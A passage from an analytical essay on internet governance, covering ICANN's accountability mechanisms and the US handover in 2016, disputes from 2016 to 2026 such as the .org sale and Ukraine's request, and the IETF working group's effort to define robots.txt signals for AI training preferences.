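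| What the Empowered Community can do | Members that must support it |
|---|---|
| Remove a director whom the nominating committee chose | 3 |
| Reject an ordinary change to the bylaws | 3 |
| Approve a change to the "fundamental" bylaws, which the board cannot make alone | 3 |
| Start a binding independent review of a board decision | 3 |
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | 4 |
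| Reject a board decision about reviews of the IANA naming functions | 4 |
| Recall every director except the president | 4 |

Any attempt fails if more than one member objects. This condition matters only for the powers that need three supporters, because when four of the five members support an attempt, at most one can object. Abstentions make the four-supporter threshold very hard to meet. The Governmental Advisory Committee may abstain from these decisions, and it will often find it hard to take a position because its governments have opposed interests. If it abstains, the other four members must all agree to reject a budget or recall the board.

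### How to remove a director

Suppose an internet user discovers that an ICANN director has concealed a business interest in a company it regulates. The director holds one of the eight seats that the nominating committee fills. The steps below follow the bylaws ICANN adopted in May 2016 (ICANN, 2016), but the dates are invented.

On 1 March, the user submits a petition to the At-Large Advisory Committee, which has 21 days to accept or reject it. Before deciding, the committee must invite the director and the board chair to discuss the complaint with the user. The committee accepts the petition on 22 March and then has seven days to find one other member of the Empowered Community to support it, or the process ends. On 29 March, the Generic Names Supporting Organization agrees to support the petition.

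ICANN must then hold a public forum within the next 21 days, unless the supporters ask to wait for its next public meeting. The director can answer the charges at the forum and in writing. The forum makes no decision, but the two supporting members can withdraw the petition if they think the matter is resolved. They don't withdraw it, and the forum period ends on 19 April.

The five members have until 10 May to support the removal, object or abstain, and silence counts as abstention. The At-Large committee and the two names organisations support it, the Governmental Advisory Committee objects, and the Address Supporting Organization abstains. With three in favour and one against, the director loses the seat as soon as ICANN's secretary receives the notice. If the Address Supporting Organization had also objected, the director would have stayed, and nobody could have used this procedure again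 during the same term.

The whole process takes up to 70 days, plus any wait for a public meeting. It is deliberately slow, to allow time to settle the dispute by talking. The removal rules differ for the community's other seats. If the address organisation had nominated the director, it alone could have removed that director, by a three-quarters majority under its own procedures. The rest of the community could have commented, but could have removed the director only by recalling the whole board.

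If the board refuses to comply, ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) allow the Empowered Community to sue in any court with jurisdiction over ICANN, and forbid ICANN to argue that the community is not a legal person. For other disputes, the community can take the board to an independent review before three arbitrators. ICANN pays the community's legal costs, and if the board loses, it must comply within 30 days. This private association can therefore enforce its decisions against the board, but only because a state's courts back it.

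### Opposition in 2016

The plan met its most serious resistance in Congress. Spending laws already prevented NTIA from giving up its role before the end of September 2016. In June, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the Protecting Internet Freedom Act, which would have stopped NTIA from letting the contract lapse without Congress's approval. Cruz argued that the transition would give governments such as Russia, China and Iran more influence over the internet and make censorship easier. In September he tried to add a similar restriction to a spending bill needed to keep the government open, but Congress passed the bill without it.

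Cruz's fear had some basis in the new bylaws, which let governments take part in decisions to overrule the board, when before they could only advise it. The bylaws also made it harder for the board to reject the governments' consensus advice. But advice counts as consensus only if no government on the committee formally objects, so the United States could deny that status to any proposal it disliked by objecting. Governments also cannot vote when the community challenges a board decision that followed their advice. A hostile majority on the board could seriously damage the root zone, but ICANN does not control websites' content, so it would be poorly suited to censoring a newspaper's articles.

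Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued in the last days of September, arguing, among other things, that the administration was giving away government property without permission from Congress. NTIA had argued in June that Congress had never made any agency responsible for the domain name system, so NTIA was simply a customer that had decided to stop buying a service. The same lack of legislation, which Froomkin had used against the Commerce Department in 2000, had weakened the government's position when it created the arrangement but now made it easier to leave.

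Other critics accepted the aim but thought the plan was too complicated. Gross (2015), in *Proposal for Creation of Community Veto for Key ICANN Decisions*, had suggested that a few bylaw changes could let ICANN's existing groups overturn board decisions without a radical change to its legal structure. Vint Cerf, who chaired ICANN's board from 2000 to 2007, wrote of the final design that "it remains to be seen how well the system will work" (quoted in Domain Mondo).

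They had a point, since the rules for removing a single director fill about 13 pages of the 2016 bylaws and few internet users could follow them without help. But some of the complexity had a purpose. A veto is of little use if nobody has the legal standing to enforce it, so the community needed an association that could go to court. The repeated thresholds also make it hard for one group, such as the domain name industry, to take over the board.

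On the afternoon of 30 September 2016, a federal judge in Texas refused to block the transition. Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reports that the contract expired at midnight. From 1 October, the United States no longer had a formal role in approving changes to the root zone.

### A community's plan on a government's terms

Mueller's later history of these events, introduced in the Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), starts from the founders' plan for an internet community that would govern itself. By this account, the transition completed that plan 16 years after the White Paper's deadline. There is good evidence for this view, since the three communities wrote their own plans, the accountability group invented the Empowered Community, and the government kept no veto over the plans or the Empowered Community.

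The transition can also be seen as a state choosing its successor. NTIA decided when the process would start, who would run it and which kinds of organisation could not replace it. It then judged the result, and could have extended the contract for up to three more years if it had been dissatisfied. Other governments had no equivalent chance to reject the plan. ICANN also remained a California corporation under American law, which had been one of their main complaints at the UN summits.

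The evidence supports a different answer for each function. NTIA had never been much involved with protocol parameters or addresses, and the IETF and the regional registries could already speak for the people who used them. In their plans, they mostly described existing arrangements that would have worked without the US government. The government had much more influence over domain names. It had created ICANN's position by contract, and it ruled out the main alternative, an intergovernmental body, before anyone had written a plan.

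Mueller's 2013 claim that the United States had irretrievably lost the initiative therefore looks too strong. In the same article, he regretted that it had not acted earlier, when it could have influenced the transition and ensured that an independent ICANN had clear limits and new forms of accountability. Five months later, the US government began to do nearly that. The Montevideo Statement probably hastened its decision to give up oversight, although it had promised to do so since 1998 and never said that Snowden was the reason.

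It also helped the participants to agree that the contract would have continued if they had not produced a plan NTIA could accept, and hardly any of them wanted that. They were negotiating over a service that already worked and that everyone needed. A group trying to govern frontier AI models would have neither advantage unless a government already controlled something the developers needed and was prepared to hand it over on conditions.

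## How ICANN has been held to account without a government overseer, 2016 to 2026

After the US contract ended, ICANN's board still had to answer to the Empowered Community, arbitrators and the courts. None had much experience restraining it under the new bylaws. In several disputes over the next ten years, a government made ICANN change course.

### The sale of .org

On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry (PIR), the non-profit that runs .org, to a new private equity firm called Ethos Capital. The Internet Society would receive about $1 billion as an endowment. PIR would become a for-profit business and take on a $360 million loan to help pay for its own purchase.

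Many charities and campaign groups use .org, and they feared higher prices and weaker protection for free expression. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), PIR's revenue was nearly $95 million in 2018, so the loan was almost four times its annual revenue. PIR managed more than 10.5 million names, so each extra dollar per name would bring in over $10 million a year. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices only months earlier, when it renewed PIR's contract. California's attorney general later reported that more than 3,000 public comments had opposed the change and six had supported it.

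PIR tried to reassure its customers by offering to add commitments to its contract. It would limit price rises until June 2027 and create a Stewardship Council with a veto over changes to its policies on censorship and users' data. But PIR's own board would approve the council's members, and ICANN would have to enforce the promises.

The Empowered Community had no vote on the sale. PIR's contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that approval. ICANN's staff asked PIR for more information three times, and the two sides extended the deadline five times.

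Meanwhile, California's attorney general had begun an investigation. The state supervises charitable corporations, and ICANN (2020) acknowledged in January that it was therefore subject to the attorney general's regulation. On 15 April the attorney general, Becerra (2020), told ICANN in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* that it "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He objected that Ethos had no track record and had not identified the new services meant to cover the loan and PIR's new tax bills. He ended by warning that his office would take whatever action was necessary to protect Californians and non-profits.

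The board rejected the sale on 30 April. Its reasons were close to Attorney General Becerra's: the debt, the untested owner, investors whose stakes PIR would not fully disclose, and a council that might not be independent. It also did not want ICANN to have to police PIR's relations with its customers. The board said Becerra's letter was one factor but did not decide the matter alone. Ethos called the refusal a "dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*).

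No one can know whether the board would have refused without the letter. Objections had begun to arrive two days after the announcement, and the board had held about 30 briefings on the sale. Still, approval would probably have meant a legal fight with the official who supervises ICANN. The federal government had given up its role in 2016, but a state government still had one, and used it on behalf of many more people than its own residents. A charity in Nairobi that disliked the sale, for example, benefited from the intervention of an official elected only by Californians.

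### Ukraine's request

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to cut off Russian domains. Deputy prime minister Fedorov (2022) argued that Russian propaganda websites had helped make the war's crimes possible and that users would look for more reliable information under other domains. He made three requests of ICANN and announced a separate one to RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe.

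| What Ukraine asked for | Who could do it | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke .ru, .рф and .su | ICANN, with Verisign | Names in those domains would stop working as stored answers expired |
| Help to revoke the security certificates of sites in those domains | The authorities that issued the certificates | Browsers would warn visitors away |
| Shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg | ICANN, which ran the ones Fedorov listed | Small, because resolvers could query copies elsewhere |
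| Withdraw Russian members' IP addresses | RIPE NCC | Uncertain, because networks could keep using the numbers |

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request within days. In a reply quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, he wrote that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions. He said its main job for country domains was to check that requests came from authorised parties in the country concerned. He also said that ICANN could not act on one country's request about another's domain, and that doing so would permanently damage trust in the system. RIPE NCC also refused, saying that wars and political disputes should not affect the means of communication.

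Marby was right about the rules, and they were the main obstacle, since governments no longer had to approve the change. If ICANN had removed .ru, other countries would have had to consider whether they might be next, and some might have prepared their own root. ICANN therefore had a strong interest in staying neutral, whatever its staff thought of the war.

The refusal is also good evidence in favour of the 2016 transition. Under the old contract, the US government would have been authorising every change to .ru's entry while it imposed sanctions on Russia, and other governments would have found it harder to believe that the root was neutral. ICANN's refusal to disconnect a country at a government's request also counts against Senator Cruz's warning that an independent ICANN would make censorship easier.

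ICANN stayed neutral and so gave Ukraine no help against a state that had attacked it. Under Marby's position, ICANN can still remove a domain by the ordinary procedure. Domain Incite pointed out that nothing in the letter would stop ICANN from retiring .su, the old Soviet domain, once the right policy was in place.

### Privacy law and the WHOIS directory

Anyone could once look up who had registered a .com or .org name, because ICANN's contracts required registries and registrars to publish the holder's contact details through a directory service called WHOIS. Police, security researchers and trademark lawyers relied on it, and privacy advocates had objected to it for years.

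The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. Many registrars worried that they could not obey both the GDPR and their contracts with ICANN. The EU had adopted the law two years earlier, but ICANN's community had still not agreed on a new policy.

The board used an emergency power eight days before the deadline. Under the contracts, two-thirds of the directors can impose a temporary rule if it is necessary for security or stability and as narrow as feasible. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2018) adopted a rule that required registrars to keep collecting all the data but let them publish much less of it. The public was guaranteed only a domain name's registrar, status, and creation and expiry dates, plus a web form or anonymous email address for contacting the holder.

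The board could renew the rule every 90 days for up to a year, and had to start work on a permanent policy at once. The community finished its main recommendations in 2019, but turning them into contractual language took much longer because they affected 20 other policies and procedures. ICANN (2024) published the final text in February 2024 and called it an example of how effective the multistakeholder model can be. The policy took effect on 21 August 2025, more than seven years after the emergency rule, and interim requirements applied in the meantime. ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) did not include a timeline for answering urgent requests for hidden data until May 2026.

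ICANN also tried to defend its contracts in court. When EPAG, a German registrar, decided to stop collecting some of the contact details that its contract required, ICANN asked for an injunction. The appeal court in Cologne refused in August 2018 and, as ICANN (2018) reported, did not think its decision depended on how to interpret the GDPR. A second refusal followed in September, leaving ICANN without a ruling on what the law required.

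Governments were on both sides of this dispute. The board thought its emergency rule might contradict advice from the governments' advisory committee at ICANN, partly because European privacy regulators had given different guidance. It adopted the rule anyway and, at the committee's request, postponed a formal decision to reject the advice. A government can thus get much more from ICANN by passing a law that binds registrars than by sending a representative to the committee, at least if its market is as large as the EU's.

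ICANN's policy allowed companies to hide more contact data than the GDPR required, and hiding every record is often cheaper than working out which ones the law protects. Interisle's *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study* found that registrars and registries had hidden the contact data for 57% of generic domain names, perhaps five times as much as the law required. With names registered through privacy services included, the public could no longer identify 86.5% of holders, compared with 24% before.

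ICANN's Business Constituency, whose members wanted access to the data, helped sponsor the study, according to Chapin (2021). This sponsorship is a reason for caution about the "five times" estimate, which depends on a judgement about what the law requires. It matters less for the overall rise in hidden records, since the emergency rule was designed to let more records be hidden.

### What a claimant can win from the arbitrators

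A company can challenge ICANN through the Independent Review Process (IRP), the arbitration also open to the Empowered Community. The company must show that ICANN violated its own articles or bylaws and that the violation harmed the company. The arbitrators can declare a violation and order one side to pay costs, and their decisions have been binding since 2016. But they cannot replace the board's reasonable business judgement with their own, so a claimant who wins usually gets a new decision from the same board.

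In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, a reply to Charles Mok's article about ICANN as a guide for AI, Bekele (2026) argues that this makes winning almost worthless. Bekele has a stake in the argument as the founder of DotConnectAfrica, which applied to run .africa and fought ICANN for years after its application failed.

Bekele's organization, DotConnectAfrica, applied to run the .africa domain, but the African Union supported a rival application. ICANN's board rejected DotConnectAfrica's application on the advice of the governments' committee. In 2015 the arbitrators ruled that the board had violated ICANN's bylaws. ICANN resumed its evaluation of the application, which then failed for lack of support from African governments, and the rival got the domain. DotConnectAfrica sued in California, but the court held that it could not sue because it had told the arbitrators that it had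 no other forum. Bekele says the case uncovered misconduct by ICANN's staff, an allegation that never went to trial.

Bekele counts more than a dozen reviews since ICANN invited applications for new domains in 2012, and discusses five.

| Case | Result of the review | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| .africa | The claimant won | Its application failed on other grounds |
| .inc, .llc and .llp | The claimant, Dot Registry, won, and ICANN had to pay $235,000 | ICANN still denied its applications |
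| .amazon | The claimant, Amazon, won | Amazon got the domain after several more years of dispute |
| Namecheap's challenge to the end of price limits on .org and other domains | The claimant won on transparency | The contracts stayed the same |
| .persiangulf | The arbitrators dismissed the case in January 2026, after 11 years | They had learned that the claimant company had not existed since 2018 |

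Bekele chose these cases to make a point and gives no total for wins and losses, so they can't establish how often claimants win. They do show that a win often leaves the outcome unchanged. That isn't unusual, since a court that finds fault with a government agency's decision often sends it back, and the agency may reach the same result through a better process. Amazon did get what it wanted, but Bekele attributes that to political intervention, and Amazon had the money to wait.

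Cost is a stronger objection, since Bekele puts the legal fees for a review in the millions of dollars, which rules out most individuals and small charities. The Namecheap case is the most troubling of the five for .org users because the price limits did not come back, even though the arbitrators found that ICANN had not been open enough about how it removed them. The .africa and Dot Registry decisions came before the transition was complete, so they are weak evidence about the stronger rules of 2016.

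### Replacing a registry or a root server operator

ICANN's board can at least be challenged and removed under written procedures. The regional address registries and root server operators do equally important work, but when the 2016 rules took effect, there was no settled way to replace one that failed.

AFRINIC, the IP address registry for Africa, is a company in Mauritius. In 2021 it tried to take back more than six million IP addresses from one of its members, Cloud Innovation, which it accused of breaking the terms on which it had received them. Cloud Innovation sued, and the litigation at one point froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. By 2022 AFRINIC's board had too few directors to make decisions. Mauritius's Supreme Court appointed a receiver in September 2023. An election in June 2025 collapsed in a dispute over proxy votes, and members chose a new board that September.

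For about three years, Africa's regional internet registry, one of five worldwide, had no working board, and a national court had more influence over its future than ICANN or the other registries did. African networks kept their addresses during this period, and traffic continued to flow. ICANN's criteria, which date from 2001, describe how to recognise a new registry but not how to withdraw recognition from an existing one. The registries have since been drafting rules for withdrawing recognition.

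The root servers have a similar gap. Each of the 13 named servers is now a cluster of machines in many places. Three US government bodies, NASA, the Defense Department and an Army laboratory, run one each. Karl Auerbach, the former ICANN director, wrote in March 2026 that he still knew of no legal relationship between ICANN and the operators, though he had not followed the subject closely.

A working group has proposed a council that could revoke a root server operator's status. Under its principles, no operator could publish an altered root zone. In CircleID's *ICANN’s Ultimate Demise?*, the lawyer Michael Palage called it "tone-deaf" to let a committee under a California corporation take a root server away from the US military. He warned that President Trump might respond with an order to reclaim the IANA functions. Milton Mueller replied in the comments that the servers are global infrastructure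 and that the US share of them is a historical accident. He saw no harm in the US losing one or two, and said the military's servers are among the worst performers.

Mueller has the better argument about the gap, since a system that can't remove a bad operator depends on never having one. Other governments also want a root server, and someone has to decide who gets it. But Mueller's reply doesn't answer Palage's warning about power. A council's vote to revoke the Army's status as an operator would take effect only if ICANN and the resolver operators acted on it and the US government accepted the result. The US government gave up its contract with ICANN, but it still has many other ways to put pressure on ICANN, a California corporation.

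### Participation and consent

Critics make the more basic complaint that the people who take part in these bodies have no authority to decide for everyone else. Lu Heng's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* (CircleID, 2026) distinguishes a stakeholder, whom a decision affects, from a principal, who authorises it. ICANN's 85th meeting had 2,195 participants, but the average session had only 47 people in the room. The committee that speaks for the billions of individual users has 15 members. Lu Heng concludes that ICANN has mistaken attendance for authorisation.

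Lu Heng runs Cloud Innovation, the company that fought AFRINIC in court, and LARUS, which leases out IP addresses. Lu Heng wants binding decisions to depend on accountability to network operators, which would favour businesses like these over people who only use the internet. But the distinction is sound, since ICANN has not held a public election since 2000.

People who take part in ICANN mostly trust it. The political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte surveyed more than 400 participants in 2018 and 2019. In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), they found fairly high confidence on average, strongest among people at the centre, such as board members, and weaker among those further from it. Such a survey can show that ICANN isn't about to lose its participants, but not that the wider public consents, since most internet users have never heard of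 ICANN and people who gave up on it rarely attend its meetings.

Defenders can answer that the system works and that users care more about that. Palage, who considers ICANN captured and broken, still says the root servers handle trillions of queries a day without trouble. David Conrad noted in the same comments that every attempt at a competing root has failed. No government has taken control of ICANN since 2016, and the root zone has survived a war between two countries that depend on it.

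This is strong evidence that ICANN and the operators are competent, but weaker evidence that people accept their authority. Leaving the common root is so disruptive that even a badly governed ICANN would keep most of its users. The root might be equally reliable whether or not the board had listened to outside views on .org prices.

The UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, known as WSIS+20, gave governments a chance to change the arrangement. Huston (2025), the chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry, was pessimistic and thought the most likely result was a shift towards treaties and UN bodies. In *The End of Multi-Stakeholderism?*, Huston argued that the multi-stakeholder model had depended on American diplomacy, which the United States was no longer willing or trusted enough to provide. Huston added that many countries had watched a few American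 companies take most of the internet's wealth.

The review ended in December 2025 without that shift. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) reports that the review made the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent. The IGF had previously had temporary mandates of five and later ten years. The review also called for a stronger secretariat, more work between the annual meetings, and a separate track for governments.

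Huston's forecast was wrong about the review, but it could still be right about what governments do. States gave up very little by making a discussion forum permanent, and they can still pass laws like the GDPR. Huston cited a domain hosting company's warning that Russia might require its domain holders to move to approved Russian providers. A government can do that without taking anything from ICANN or asking the UN.

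## The IETF's attempt to agree on AI training preferences, 2024 to 2026

Since January 2025, the IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) has been trying to agree on how a website's owner can tell AI developers what they may do with the site's content. The work grew out of an Internet Architecture Board workshop in Washington in 2024. Publishers, search engine companies and AI companies take part and want different things, so AIPREF is the closest available test of whether the IETF can settle a commercially contested question about AI by rough consensus. Governments can give legal weight to a technical standard that engineers meant to be voluntary, and this possibility has complicated the group's work.

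### What a robots.txt file can express

Suppose a cook runs a recipe website that earns money from advertisements. She wants search engines to list her recipes, because most of her visitors arrive that way. But she doesn't want companies to train chatbots on them, or an AI assistant to fetch a recipe and summarise it for someone who then has no reason to visit her site.

Her main tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages they may fetch. The IETF published a specification for it in 2022. The cook's file might look like this:

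```
User-Agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
```

In the first group of lines, the site owner asks a crawler called ExampleBot to fetch nothing. The asterisk in the second group stands for every other crawler, which may fetch anything outside the /drafts/ folder. If two rules cover the same page, the one with the longer path applies. The file is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it and still fetch the pages.

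A site owner can use robots.txt to state which pages crawlers may fetch, but not how those pages may be used afterwards. If a company uses one crawler to gather pages for both its search index and its AI models, the site owner has to accept both uses or refuse both. When AI companies use separate crawlers, the owner has to list each one by name. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) describes site owners who must constantly update a growing list.

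### The charter and the European code

The group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, calls for a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. It excludes technical enforcement, checks on crawlers' identities, registries of preferences, and audits of AI training.

These exclusions matter because only the choice of format is a coordination problem. Everyone gains from a single format, since site owners can then write one file that crawlers can read. Compliance is a collective-action problem, because a developer that honours a refusal gives up data its rivals may still use, and outsiders can rarely tell what went into a model. The charter gives the group no way to detect or penalise breaches.

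The group has divided the work between two drafts. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, would add a new type of line to robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

With this file, the cook lets every crawler fetch her pages, refuses AI training and permits search. The preference applies only to pages a crawler collects after reading the new line, so it does not affect copies a company already holds.

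The other draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines "train-ai" and "search". If a page carries two conflicting preferences, the more restrictive one applies, although a contract between the site and a developer can override either. The draft lets anyone who receives a preference decide whether to follow it.

The European Union may narrow that freedom. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories, which according to Cooper include most of the largest American and European developers, promise to respect machine-readable preferences. The drafting of the code helped prompt the IETF to start the group.

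The code mentions the IETF's robots.txt specification and "any subsequent version" of it, as Needham (2025) of the BBC pointed out on the group's mailing list. Illyes and Thomson's draft would update that specification if the IETF approved it. The working group's definitions could then become part of what the signatories had promised to obey, although no legislature had voted on them.

Participants disagreed about how likely this was. At the group's November 2025 sessions, one participant argued that the European Commission would probably treat an extension of robots.txt as binding, while Paul Keller, the vocabulary's co-editor, said that current EU law made none of the work mandatory. This account comes from the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), which is AI-generated and not the official record. Needham thought the worry was valid and had influenced the whole discussion. Companies have good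 reason to fight over a definition if they expect a regulator to enforce it.

The threat of regulation also gave technology companies a reason to want the IETF to succeed, because if it produced nothing, they might face a rule they liked less. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology industry association's blog, Wham (2026) urged the Commission to support international standards and not to mandate its own opt-outs.

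### The failed last call

The group was due to finish by August 2025. It met in London that July, and Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) described growing agreement in some areas but a continuing dispute over a broad category for AI use. Open Future is the policy organisation where Keller works, and its proposal was the basis of the vocabulary. It reported that the chairs thought there was reasonable consensus. On 5 September the chairs issued a two-week last call.

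The draft had a top-level category called "automated processing", which contained search and AI training. AI training in turn included a narrower category for generative AI. Participants objected to all four categories.

Needham's message shows why a publisher might prefer no standard to this draft. The draft let a site permit search, which it described as directing users to where a page came from. A search engine could write an AI answer, add a few links, and argue that this counted as search. The draft excluded summaries, but Needham doubted that the exclusion would work when search engines were building summaries into their results. No publisher could realistically refuse search, so publishers would have to permit the use they most wanted to stop. Needham also thought "automated processing" was much too broad, because it covered uses unrelated to AI.

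Other participants objected to the whole approach. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) summarises their argument that AI is a technique, not a purpose, so a preference about AI is a bit like a preference about whether programmers may use Python. Search engines use AI at many stages, so if the cook refused "AI" and a search engine took her literally, her recipes might disappear from its results.

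In November the chairs told the IETF's Montreal meeting that the last call had failed. According to their slides, *AI Preferences*, the group had seemed to be converging after an earlier meeting in Brussels, but many new participants had joined since then, and it had not been clear how strongly people disagreed. The group had already moved its deadline to August 2026, and the chairs said nobody could predict whether it would meet that one either.

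AIPREF's newcomers could get their way by showing that the group had not yet reached consensus, whereas the banks that came late to TLS 1.3 needed a consensus to get theirs. The failed last call stopped a document while serious objections remained unanswered, which is what Resnick thinks such a step should do. It also showed that the earlier agreement had depended on who was taking part.

### Three uses of one recipe

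At a meeting in Zürich that October, participants rewrote the vocabulary to focus on what a system shows its users, but they discarded much of the new version within weeks.

| Version | Categories |
|---|---|
| September 2025, at last call | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| October 2025, after Zürich | Foundation model production, AI output, search; automated processing unresolved |
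| December 2025 | Foundation model production, search |
| August 2026 | AI model training, search |

The group removed the categories it couldn't agree on. By March 2026, according to that month's minutes (IETF, 2026), the chairs were aiming for what they called a minimum viable product. The cook's three wishes illustrate the remaining disputes.

The owner of a recipe site may want search engines to list her recipes but not want anyone to train AI on them. The IETF working group found at its Zürich meeting that these wishes conflict. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* records a search company's representatives confirming that even a traditional page of links depends heavily on models trained on the pages in the index. If "no training" covered those models, a search engine could not properly rank a site that had refused training. The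 group decided to let permission for search include training, as long as the company uses the resulting models only for search.

The group also had to decide what counts as a search result. Participants in Zürich disagreed so much about the word "search" that they used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder. They provisionally settled on a link plus verbatim excerpts, which would exclude AI summaries. But a strict verbatim rule would also exclude a translated excerpt or one that software reads aloud to a blind user. At an April 2026 meeting in Toronto, three-quarters of those polled wanted to drop the word "verbatim", according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). Keller and Thomson's August draft requires a link, allows translation and similar changes, and excludes summaries.

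"Training" looked simpler but also caused problems. Companies train small models to recognise spam or images of child abuse, and few site owners would want to prevent that. One option in Toronto covered only models with generative abilities or purposes. Its critics feared that a company could train a model for some harmless purpose and later use it to generate text. Participants strongly preferred a broader definition that covered AI models in general. By August, however, the draft again limited training to models "used to generate synthetic content". The new wording partly addresses the critics' concern because it depends on how a company uses the model rather than why the company built it.

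The group has no definition that covers the cook's third wish, that AI assistants should not summarise her recipes. Participants call this use grounding, retrieval-augmented generation, or AI use. When someone asks an assistant how to make a lentil soup, the system searches for relevant pages and passes their text to a model, which writes an answer from it. The model's parameters don't change, so refusing to allow training doesn't prevent this use.

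Publishers in Toronto said this kind of crawling was replacing search traffic and small sites were losing many of their visitors. They also worried about answers that wrongly attributed mistakes to them, such as "Frankenstein recipes" assembled from several sources. Needham had cited BBC research in which AI assistants added errors and bias that were not in the original articles.

But a broad refusal could also affect readers, such as a visitor who pastes the soup recipe into a chatbot to convert the measurements or has an assistant read it aloud. EDRLab, which works on digital publishing, distinguishes content that a person deliberately gives to a model from content that a system fetches without the person's knowledge. That distinction is sensible, but a user who pastes in only the recipe's web address falls between the two. The group was still arguing about such cases in late August 2026.

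### What each side wants

The publishers mainly fear that a search engine will penalize them for refusing to let their content be used in AI answers. EDRLab complains that the dominant search engines build both services from the same index and claim that a site which permits search but refuses AI input will lose its place in search results. A separate preference would hardly help the cook if using it made her recipes impossible to find. The March 2026 minutes record a similar concern about refusing AI training, and some participants called the problem an imbalance of power.

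Search companies want definitions that cover what users see but not the internal process that produces it. They have a fair technical reason, since ranking has used AI for years, and a commercial one, since such definitions leave them free to change how they produce results. AI developers also objected to early proposals that would have restricted internal uses with no output to users. The "AI output" category was meant to address those objections while giving publishers some control over AI answers. Participants in Montreal found it too broad and confusing, and the editors removed it.

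Other participants represent people who want to use the web's content but don't publish it or sell AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made the most public objection. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) calls automated access to public information a central value of an open internet, because journalists, researchers and watchdog groups use crawlers to report the news and find security flaws. Noble had argued in Montreal that a catch-all category was wrong in principle, since it would inevitably cover good uses nobody had thought of. Noble and Ted Hardie, a long-standing IETF participant, also thought balancing publishers' interests against users' was a job for legislators.

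Under the drafts, a preference doesn't block access. A university can fetch the cook's pages for a study of diets even if she refuses AI training, and it has made no promise under the European code. But institutions are cautious, and a library's lawyers may advise it to obey any published refusal, whether or not the law requires that.

The December 2025 version, Keller and Thomson (2025), included a list of reasons that might justify ignoring a preference, such as research, education, preservation and accessibility, to reassure such institutions. Needham had asked the group to delete an earlier list and leave such exceptions to policymakers. In Toronto one participant wanted to keep the examples for the sake of libraries and universities, and another thought that writing exceptions went beyond the group's charter. By August the list had been replaced with a statement that the draft does not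 address what might justify following or ignoring a preference. Both sides can accept that wording, but it won't help the library's lawyers.

The EFF's objection was strongest against "automated processing", which the group removed after Montreal. It is weaker against a preference about training generative models, since a journalist who scrapes a public database is not training one. But the dispute over AI use could bring the problem back, because any category broad enough to cover every AI answer might also cover the tools that disabled people and researchers use.

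The August 2026 draft still carried a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", and the group had not finished the standard by the end of that month. By autumn 2026 it had been working for less than two years, while the median RFC published in 2020 had taken more than three, so the delay alone doesn't prove that the process had broken down. Simcoe's finding that commercial conflict slows standards suggests that the original target of eight months was unrealistic.

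### The October 2026 opt-out

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works for Anthropic, posted a draft that took a shorter route. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced plans to support it. The lines below come from Kelley's example, as quoted by Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
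```

The first line of a robots.txt group normally names a crawler, but here it names a purpose, AI training. "Disallow" is therefore a request that companies not train AI on the pages, although their crawlers may still fetch them. The group covers the whole site except its press kit.

An asterisk group, which addresses every crawler, does not count as a statement about training. The cook would therefore have to add the new group to express this preference, but she would no longer need to keep a list of AI crawlers, at least for companies that honour the new name.

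The design's main advantage, which Kelley emphasises in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, is that it uses only the existing grammar of robots.txt. Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise, so it would ignore a "Content-Usage" line until Google updated the software. But many crawlers can already read a group with an unfamiliar name. The companies still have to make their systems act on that group, and none of the first three had done so by 1 November.

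Site owners who now refuse Microsoft's AI uses through the older NoArchive and NoCache settings have a practical reason to switch. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will stop treating those settings as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027. Owners who have not added the new group by then will lose their protection.

The opt-out's scope also varies between companies. Google will apply it to grounding in its Gemini assistant as well as to training. The cook would welcome that, but a site that wanted Gemini to cite its pages without training on them could not express that choice with the new group.

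| Use of a recipe | The cook's wish | August 2026 vocabulary | October 2026 opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
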